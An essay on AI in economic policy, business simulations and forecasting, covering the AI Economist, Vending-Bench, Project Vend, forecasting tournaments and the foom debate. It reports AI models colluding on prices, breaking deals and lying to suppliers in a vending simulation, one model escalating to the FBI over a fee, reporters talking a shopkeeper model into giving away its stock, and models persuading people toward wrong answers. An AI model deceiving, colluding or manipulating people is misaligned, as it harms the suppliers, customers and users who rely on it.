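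A second paper called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) added another objective, the workers' average well-being, weighted toward those with low incomes. With four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by 12% on equality times productivity and 8% on well-being. With ten, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The objective also affected how the standard policies compared. The Saez taxes always beat a version of US federal taxes on well-being, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. The researchers chose both objectives, and they present a designer's freedom to choose any other as an advantage.

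The simulation produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. Skilled workers became builders and the others sold them materials. When the top builder faced a higher tax rate, the builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less even though the rate did not apply to them. The Saez formula leaves out such effects. Highly skilled workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between good and bad years. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 50.

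Zheng and colleagues state that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, since the simulated workers adapt to each new policy. This is partly right. The method does better than a formula that treats behaviour as fixed, and it follows Lucas's advice to start from what people want and can do. But the researchers had to invent what the simulated workers want and can do, and if real workers differ in either respect, their responses will differ too.

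An experiment with people showed how easily this happens. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues paid Americans about $20 an hour to play a simplified version in groups of four. The team removed trading because it had found no trading screen that people could use well, and it divided the income brackets by three because people earned less than the programs had. Some participants blocked others from the wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the trained workers had not learned to do. The planner's taxes lost the advantage they had shown in the simulation, doing only about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity. In a second batch of games, the planner's taxes did better than every alternative on weighted well-being, which is a respectable result for a policy moved from programs to people with so little adjustment.

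Real taxpayers have many options that the simulated workers lacked. They can move abroad, hire accountants, work for cash, retire, lobby the government or vote it out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the AI Economist's taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that people can't respond in ways the simulation leaves out. The AI Economist team acknowledges these limits and does not recommend its tax rates for any real economy. It gave the same warning about a later version in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021).

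### Where business and politics are closer to games

These differences are easy to overstate, because business and politics also have some clear measures of success. Firms track profit, and auditors check the figure. Elections take place on known dates and have winners. A campaign manager who wants to win has a goal nearly as clear as a chess player's, regardless of what voters want from the winner.

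Many problems inside a firm or a ministry are also stable. A supermarket that forecasts tomorrow's demand for bread has millions of past sales to learn from and finds out the next day how well it did. Its customers never see the forecast, so they can react only to what is on the shelves. The theory of performative prediction supports some optimism here, since Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the loss, any stable model is close to the best one when reactions are weak. A small lender's forecasts will hardly affect the economy, but thousands of lenders using the same model may have a large combined effect.

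Rules usually change slowly and in public. The Senate's 60-vote threshold for nominees, for example, lasted nearly four decades. AlphaZero needed new training for every game, but the best models can now work out the unstated rules of small video games as they play. A language model can also read a new law on the day it passes, but it still has to guess what people will do under it.

Human experts also have to guess, so these obstacles do not imply that machines must do worse than people. Lucas aimed his critique at models that economists had built by hand, and political advisers cannot practise on a copy of the Senate. The obstacles do remove the advantage AlphaZero gained from self-play, where it could run millions of trials under the conditions of the real match. A program may have other advantages, such as having processed far more records than any adviser could read.

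The human advantage in choosing the goal has little to do with skill. When Amira, Ben and Chloe settle on an order of voting and build the clinic, their decision binds the town because its voters elected them. A program might suggest a plan that all three like better, perhaps a smaller clinic and a cheaper road, but they would still have to vote for it.

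## How AI performs at running businesses and forecasting events

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, has been giving language models small businesses to run since early 2025. Its first test, Vending-Bench, simulates a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the site, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Its score is the value of its cash and goods at the end. Each task is easy, but doing all of them consistently over months of simulated time is hard.

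In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the only person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Failed runs often began with a small mistake, such as assuming an order had arrived when it hadn't, and later decisions relied on that error. In one run, Claude declared the business closed, then tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI when the account was still charged the daily fee.

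Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor to Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs reported an average final balance of $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

In July 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines in a simulation set on a busy San Francisco street, and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

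Vending-Bench lacks some of the properties of a game, since the model can write any email and doesn't know how customers will respond to a price. But it is still a simulation with a single score, and bad decisions have no real consequences. The score also leaves out much that matters to a business, such as the legal risk of price-fixing, which is illegal in the United States, and the risk of losing suppliers by deceiving them. A balance of $11,182 therefore shows that a model can keep a simulated business going for a year, but not that business owners would want it to run a real one.

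### Project Vend, with real customers

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people filled the shelves.

It found suppliers for unusual requests without much trouble, but it was a poor trader. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic's employees a discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but offered them again within days. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800.

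Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second phase had gone better, with few loss-making weeks. However, *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) points out that the team had introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. In a simulator, the team could have replayed the same month with one change at a time.

The model was still easy to talk into things. The same month, *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded a version of the shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation. Most shops don't have customers who try this hard to trick the owner, but real customers can try things that a simulator's designer didn't think of. Project Vend also had no human shopkeeper working under the same conditions, so it can't show how much worse the model was than a person.

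By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes the company's move into real cafés, shops and radio stations, and how records of these businesses can become repeatable tests. Such a test would start from real events, but the records can't show how customers would have responded to a different offer.

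### Mini Amusement Parks

In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) built a management game that demands more planning. The player runs a park on a 20-by-20 grid and takes one action a day, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or choosing what to research. Guests then visit and decide partly at random where to spend their money. The score is the park's value after 50 days in easy mode or 100 in medium mode. In medium mode, players must also pay for research to unlock better rides.

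GPT-5, the best model tested, reached 8.8% of the human score in easy mode and 4.4% in medium mode. The human score is an upper bound because it comes from an online leaderboard whose players could retry each park and share strategies. The models had only the manual, so their gap with a newcomer who had the same manual must be smaller.

Some failures came from bad management. Claude and Gemini did nothing on more than 40% of their turns in medium mode. Models other than GPT-5 researched a particular expensive roller coaster in 14 runs but built it in only one of them. A simple rule for placing buildings, which favoured compact parks and put rides near water, did better than the models' choices. A hundred days of practice beforehand rarely helped, because the models tended to write notes that repeated the manual or wrongly attributed changes to their latest action.

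One experiment measured how much a perfect simulator helps. Before each action, GPT-5 Nano, a small model, tested five plans for the next four days and took the first step of the best one. When it tested the plans in the actual game, its score rose from 0.29% to 0.96% of the human score in easy mode and from 0.44% to 1.60% in medium mode. When another program built on a language model predicted the results instead, the easy score fell to 0.06%. Even with the perfect simulator, the model stayed below 2% of the human score because the search could only choose among the four-day plans that the model proposed.

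These results are for 2025 models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026, so current models may also be far better at running a park.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

No one has put a language model in charge of a government, as was done with the vending machine. The closest task researchers can measure is forecasting. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", which is narrower than persuasion in general.

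They reasoned that some events are largely unpredictable and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. If so, AI could match those forecasters but not do much better, whereas in chess it was possible to play far better than the best humans.

### Scoring a forecast

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared bots with professional forecasters since 2024 in a series now called FutureEval. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Ten professionals and the ten best bots each formed a team, whose forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' probabilities. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a question of this kind, the bots' score against the professionals is

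100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

Suppose the bots give a filing a 10% chance and the professionals give it 20%. If there is no filing, the bots gave the right answer 90% and the professionals gave it 80%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.9/0.8) = +11.8. If there is a filing, the bots score 100 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −69.3. If the true chance is 20%, the bots will win four times out of five but still lose on average, because 0.8 × 11.8 − 0.2 × 69.3 = −4.4. Nobody can observe the true chance of a single event, but over many questions forecasters do best by reporting what they really think.

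### Bots against professionals

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score in each season:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If every question were yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 would mean about 0.3% less. Even if the teams were equal, a difference at least as large as this summer's would arise by chance most of the time (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, Metaculus warned against calling a similar result a tie, because with 99 questions the true difference could have been from about −4.9 to +2.4.

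In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in spring. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.1 against the professionals.

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, and no AI had won it before, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The best bot had come 25th in June 2025 and eighth that September, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026 a bot came third, behind two people, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

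The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, though. After the 2025 result, Wilson noted that the Cup had only 60 questions and that most of the entrants were amateurs. The ranking also favours entrants with time to answer every question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

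### Beating a simple baseline

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. On ForecastBench's scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, puts the typical superforecaster at 68.9, the best specialised AI at 68.8 and ordinary people at 62.8. Someone who gave each event on a list a 68.9% chance would score 68.9 if all of them happened. Both people and AI are therefore far from perfect, although part of the gap may be impossible to close.

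The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked for forecasters who had done better than repeating that price. None of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by August had demonstrably done so, and neither had the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects to copying prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but Dominus's figures support the objection. FutureEval is the better test here because it doesn't show the bots the professionals' forecasts.

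A baseline matters just as much in business forecasting. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) found that a system from the company Samaya beat analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings 40 times out of 50. Roughly three-quarters of large American companies report higher earnings than analysts expect, partly because managers encourage cautious estimates. A program that always guessed a penny above the analysts would therefore win about 37 times out of 50 on average. This makes 40 wins much less surprising than it would be if each side had an even chance, in which case a result that good would come up about once in 80,000 tries.

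The prediction about forecasting has held so far. The bots have caught up with a team of trained people but have not clearly passed it, as one would expect if both are near the limit. The results would look the same if the bots were in the process of overtaking the team, and two close seasons are too few to tell which is happening. The bots do have other advantages, such as speed. Anthony Vassalo of the research organisation RAND said in 2025 that human forecasters would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions RAND follows.

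### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion looks weaker. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested it fairly directly in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz with bonuses for correct answers while a partner in an online chat tried to steer them towards a particular one. Participants chose a wrong answer about 46% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and about 35% of the time when a person did. Following the bad advice cost participants money, so they were persuaded against their own interest. But the sums were small, the participants may not have known that the advice was bad, and the human persuaders, though they earned a bonus for succeeding, had no special training.

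In a much larger experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Changing someone's answer on a survey doesn't show that a model could get them to act against their interests, and neither experiment compared a model with an experienced campaigner or salesperson.

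### From forecasts to decisions

The forecasting results show that AI can match skilled people without a perfect simulator of politics or the economy. Written records, current news and general reasoning are enough for many questions about the next few months. But forecasting tournaments share several properties with games. Someone else writes the questions and lists the possible answers, each question has a set date for deciding the result, and a formula scores the forecasts. Forecasters in a tournament also rarely affect the outcome, whereas a government's forecasts can change how people behave.

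Governments more often need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

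Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Imagine that half the towns in a country are by a river and half are on hills:

| | Towns that build a flood wall | Chance of flood damage without a wall | With a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| River towns | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Hill towns | 10% | 4% | 2% |

A wall halves a town's risk of damage, from 40% to 20% by the river and from 4% to 2% elsewhere. But nine out of ten towns with walls are by the river, compared with one in ten towns without walls. The average risk is therefore 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2% for towns with walls and 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6% for towns without them. A forecaster who knows only whether a town has a wall should predict more damage in towns with walls, but a mayor who decided against building a wall because of that forecast would leave the town unprotected.

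The remedy is to compare towns that are alike in other ways, and Alexander notes that an AI system can work through far more combinations of circumstances than a person could. Checking the answer is harder, because no one can observe what would have happened if a town had made the opposite decision about the wall. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This may show how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, but not how well they would predict the effects of a real policy.

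A mayor with a perfect causal forecast would still have to decide whether the wall is worth its cost and get the residents to pay for it. Harford argues that preparing a forecast can help with both, because experts and decision makers have to think through the possibilities together. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Officials who get their probabilities from a machine would miss the benefits of preparing the forecast themselves.

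## What optimists and sceptics concluded from game victories

Opinions about where AI is heading are forecasts too, and people were basing them on games before any computer could play chess well.

### The core of thought, or a racing fruit fly

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote NSS, one of the first chess programs, claimed in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". NSS chose moves in a roughly human way, using goals such as protecting the king and controlling the centre to find a few moves worth examining. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

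It took 40 years, and the winner, Deep Blue, didn't work the way a human player does. Most of the positions it examined were ones a person would never have considered. Its victory showed that a machine could beat Kasparov, but revealed little about how Kasparov thought.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, agreed with Kronrod that chess could do for the field what the fruit fly had done for genetics. But in his 1997 book review *AI as Sport*, he complained that most work on computer chess had aimed at winning tournaments. He compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing since 1910, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. Chess programs needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which he took as a measure of how little researchers understood. The historian Nathan Ensmenger also argues, in *Is chess the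 drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, that choosing chess had unintended consequences for later AI research.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had doubted the whole approach much earlier. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) named three human abilities he thought programs left out: telling the essential from the accidental, tolerating ambiguity, and "fringe consciousness", the vague awareness that helps someone find a friend's face in a crowd. He wrote that a chess player first zeroes in on a promising part of the board and only then counts out moves. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and thought people could program computers for only two. Chess was in the third, where he expected programmers' shortcuts to run into trouble eventually, and everyday language was in the fourth. He thought progress in those two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely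 different sort".

In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beat Dreyfus. His MIT critic Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, followed a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" with one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". The joke was fair, but beating an amateur did not answer Dreyfus's argument. His account of how players zero in on promising moves describes AlphaGo quite well, since its policy network picks out a few plausible moves before the search examines them. He was wrong to think that this required a new sort of computer, because AlphaGo's networks ran on digital chips.

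Deep Blue's success with a special-purpose program could mean that chess was an unusual task, or that other abilities might also need only simple programs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the second possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* quotes him as finding it tempting to speculate that general reasoning, or some ability central to programming, might also come from "some surprisingly simple algorithm".

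### Yudkowsky, Hanson and AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", their word for an AI system improving itself so fast, over weeks or even hours, that it leaves everyone else far behind. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into how to design a mind might be enough to start this. Hanson expected many firms to advance together, and thought most of an AI system's power would come from a huge stock of accumulated knowledge, which he called content.

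In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero fitted his view better than Hanson's. DeepMind had thrown away everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and the program had improved. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being no threat to professionals to being far better than them, without any program redesigning itself. One laboratory had done this without buying parts from specialised suppliers.

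He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He replied that people had the same closed system to study and took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Anyone who still expected slow progress, he argued, would have to assume that the rest of the world contains vital facts that AI cannot learn quickly, and should say so openly so that others could watch for evidence against it.

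Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was a welcome addition. But he argued that engineers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part. One more tool is therefore little evidence of whether simple tools will ever be enough for work as varied as that of a whole economy. He thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems, starting with the human brain, would be better evidence.

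Two of Yudkowsky's points were weaker than they looked. He mentioned that AlphaGo Zero used only four of Google's specialised chips, but those were for playing, and training took far more computing. DeepMind's lead was also short, because in May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an open copy of the method, and it beat top professionals.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus questioned DeepMind's claim that its program started "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. He pointed out that people had supplied the rules, the tree search, and a type of network suited to patterns that can appear anywhere on a board. AlphaGo Zero's training also used the fact that a Go position is strategically the same when rotated or reflected. Marcus concluded that AI researchers should pay more attention to what needs to be built into a system.

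DeepMind's own figures support him on the search. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 400-point gap means the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player gets. MuZero later worked without the game's rules inside its search, which weakens one of his examples, but people still designed the search itself.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from chess and Go. In both games, researchers had spent years trying to build in human experts' knowledge, and had lost to general methods that could use more computing power. The two readings are partly compatible. Sutton counts search as a general method, while Marcus counts it as built in.

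### How far one victory should move a belief

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about what AlphaGo Zero had done and disagreed about what it was evidence for. Bayes' rule makes this sort of disagreement easier to locate:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the optimists are right) / P(result if the sceptics are right)

Suppose optimists think simple, general learning methods will soon match people at most open-ended work, and sceptics think they won't. Someone who gives the optimists a 20% chance of being right starts with odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

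| Result | If optimists are right | If sceptics are right | Ratio | Belief in the optimists' view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, read Yudkowsky's way | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |
| AlphaGo Zero, read Hanson's way | 20% | 16% | 1.25 | 24% |
| The same method then wins at chess | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| AI agents write research papers that experts accept | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Experts reject the agents' papers | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |

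Each row starts again from 20%. In the first two, AlphaGo Zero's success is unlikely on either view, so it should surprise everyone, but it favours the optimists only to the extent that it should surprise the sceptics more. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, but argued that events had gone even further from Hanson's position than from his own. Hanson's answer amounts to saying that the ratio is close to 1, because his view had always allowed fast progress by narrow tools.

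Counting victories separately can also mislead, because they were not independent. Ten independent victories, each with a ratio of 1.25, would raise the belief from 20% to 70%. But once AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go, both sides had good reason to expect the method to work at chess, which shares the properties that make Go easy to learn by self-play. Researchers also chose games that suited their methods, which made success more likely whichever view was correct.

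A result in a domain that lacks these properties can change the belief much more. Success there would strongly support the optimists, so failure must count against them to some extent.

The calculation is weak because people usually choose the probabilities after they know the result. Hanson raised this problem himself during the original debate. He distrusted theories that had only explained past events, because people find it hard to tell a real explanation from one fitted afterwards. He preferred ideas that had already made successful predictions.

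### The optimists' case after AlphaZero

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that the abilities we call intelligence can all arise from trying to maximise reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that needs food has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and allow for the winter, but it doesn't need a separate goal for each of these. AlphaZero was one of their examples, because the single goal of winning had led it to learn openings, tactics and long-term strategy.

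The example also shows that the hypothesis depends on the environment, because a program that maximises its wins in an environment that contains only Go learns nothing else. The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. If it needed millions of years of experience, the hypothesis could be true in principle but of little practical use.

In 2025, Silver and Sutton considered where suitable experience might come from. They divide recent AI into an era of simulation, when programs mastered games, and an era of human data, when language models gained breadth by learning from text. They write that in the second era AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself. They want an era of experience to combine the two, with agents that learn continuously over months or years from the results of their actions.

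Their main argument is for "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. If an expert instead scores an AI system's proposals just by reading them, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who has eaten the cake, but not from an expert who has only read the recipe. An agent helping someone learn Spanish could use exam results, and one looking for stronger materials could use measurements of strength.

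They make a similar point about reasoning. An agent that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by testing ideas against the world, so an agent that only imitates people would not progress beyond the ideas of the people it learned from.

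Each of these signals can improve without the user getting what they want, as Goodhart's law would suggest. For example, a program could raise exam results by drilling students on past papers. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which signals count and how much. That seems sensible, but it brings back human judgement, and users may take months to notice that their Spanish hasn't improved.

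Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence" (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced an investment the same month. In September six more people, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, joined with the title of cofounder, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Investors take the approach seriously, but their funding isn't evidence that it works.

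Sutton started a company too, called Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the "big world hypothesis" behind Oak Lab, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He is therefore optimistic about learning from experience but agrees with the sceptics that simulators will not be enough.

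Kahn uses AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol to explain the case for grounded rewards. Experts watching the game thought the move was a mistake, so a system trained on their approval might have learned to avoid it. He adds that purists such as Silver think AI will have to discard human knowledge and learn from scratch. The move supports the case for grounded rewards but not for learning from scratch, because the version of AlphaGo that played it began by imitating people and then improved by trying to win.

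### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea of AI as a potentially superintelligent species, and predicts that its largest effects will take decades. Part of their case is that games give people the wrong intuition about how far machines can surpass them. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates three kinds of limit on human performance, with an example of each:

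| Kind of limit | Example | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Chess | Faster or deeper calculation |
| Intrinsic | Writing | Possibly nothing, if good writers are already close to the best possible |
| Knowledge | Medical research | New experiments |

The last column is an interpretation, since the slides give only the limits and examples. Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". If so, a machine with unlimited computing power would far outperform people at only a few tasks. The prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained teams at forecasting follows from the same reasoning and has held so far.

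*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from late 2023, develops the argument about knowledge with the example of a physics student who has reached the limits of the subject after 20 textbooks. Reading 180 more won't make her superhuman, because they repeat what she already knows. To learn more she has to do experiments, which are slow. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Understanding AI therefore expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks, once it had learned what people know. It also expected companies with specialised knowledge to build the best AI for their own fields, so that no single system would dominate.

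The division into three kinds of task is useful, but it is hard to tell in advance which kind a task belongs to. In 2023, research mathematics might have been classed under knowledge, because mathematicians spend years learning their field. The proofs of 2026 suggest that much of it is closer to chess. The history of chess also gives reason to doubt that people working with AI will stay ahead of AI alone. In 2005, two amateurs using several computers won a tournament ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, and some people concluded that such partnerships had a lasting advantage. But as chess programs improved, human partners came to add little. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also uses chess history to suggest how their argument may hold up over time.

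Narayanan has since made the position more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 conference address, he defends the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as AI that improves itself. The qualification is reasonable, but it makes the framework harder to refute, because many of its opponents expect AI to do exactly that.

His group is trying to measure how close such a break is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use easily verified tasks, so the three researchers asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write it up. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected"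 the papers.

Using the invented numbers above, that result would lower the belief in the optimists' view from 20% to 10%. It is good evidence that a gap exists, because the task resembles the work the optimists' prediction covers. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would take several such tests over time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run these tests regularly with newer models.

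People who doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases often point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues, who are sceptics themselves, think other sceptics should go on to ask whether drug testing itself can get faster.

### Text first, then reinforcement learning

None of the famous game-playing programs became a general system. Broad ability came from training language models on an enormous amount of human writing, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge. The most general systems were therefore the ones that used the most human knowledge, the reverse of what AlphaGo Zero's success without human games had seemed to suggest.

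*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, reviews the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013. It counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the value of human knowledge and GPT-4 as evidence for Hanson's, but considers the question too unclear for either to claim victory. It also says that the programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. That is true of AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, but OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 through self-play.

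In the retrospective, Hanson does better on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, whereas progress since 2012 has depended heavily on larger and larger machines. Hanson was also right that AI designs would become more alike and that one group's improvements would help others. But he thought well of Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world into a database by hand, which Yudkowsky dismissed. Human knowledge turned out to matter a great deal, as Hanson expected, but a fairly simple network learned it from ordinary text.

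That last point also counts against Hanson's emphasis on complicated combinations of tools. One type of network, the transformer, now handles language, images and computer code. A commenter on the retrospective judged that Yudkowsky was clearly closer to the truth on general designs and on how soon powerful AI would arrive, and that Hanson was closer on computing power and large investments. In 2017 Hanson still thought human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress. Nine years later, a single model can write large programs and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, so those past rates were a poor guide.

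Researchers returned to reinforcement learning once they had language models to apply it to. When DeepSeek tried it on a model that had seen no worked examples of long reasoning, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that no person had managed to prove.

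The optimists were therefore right that learning from results could take AI beyond human knowledge, and Understanding AI's expectation of a plateau was wrong for mathematics. That expectation looks more accurate for medicine, where rentosertib's developers still have to wait years for their trial. Silver was right about learning from results but, so far, not about starting from scratch, because the successful systems learned from people first, much as the original AlphaGo did.

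Events so far have favoured Hanson on foom. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within about two months of one another, which would be surprising if a single project had left the others behind. But Yudkowsky's argument was about what would happen after AI took over its own improvement, which no system has yet done without people. The companies' public models may also be a poor guide to what they have in their laboratories.

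Optimists and sceptics now agree on more than they did in 2017. Narayanan's slides state that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI has to learn by doing, a view Silver and Sutton share. They differ on how long this will take. Silver and Sutton think an era of experience is imminent, because agents can already use computers and many signals in the world could serve as rewards. Narayanan expects it to arrive at the speed at which people and organisations adopt AI, as happened with self-driving cars. Software agents that get their results within seconds may well develop as soon as Silver and Sutton expect, but agents that have to wait for patients, customers or voters will find it hard to move faster than Narayanan predicts.
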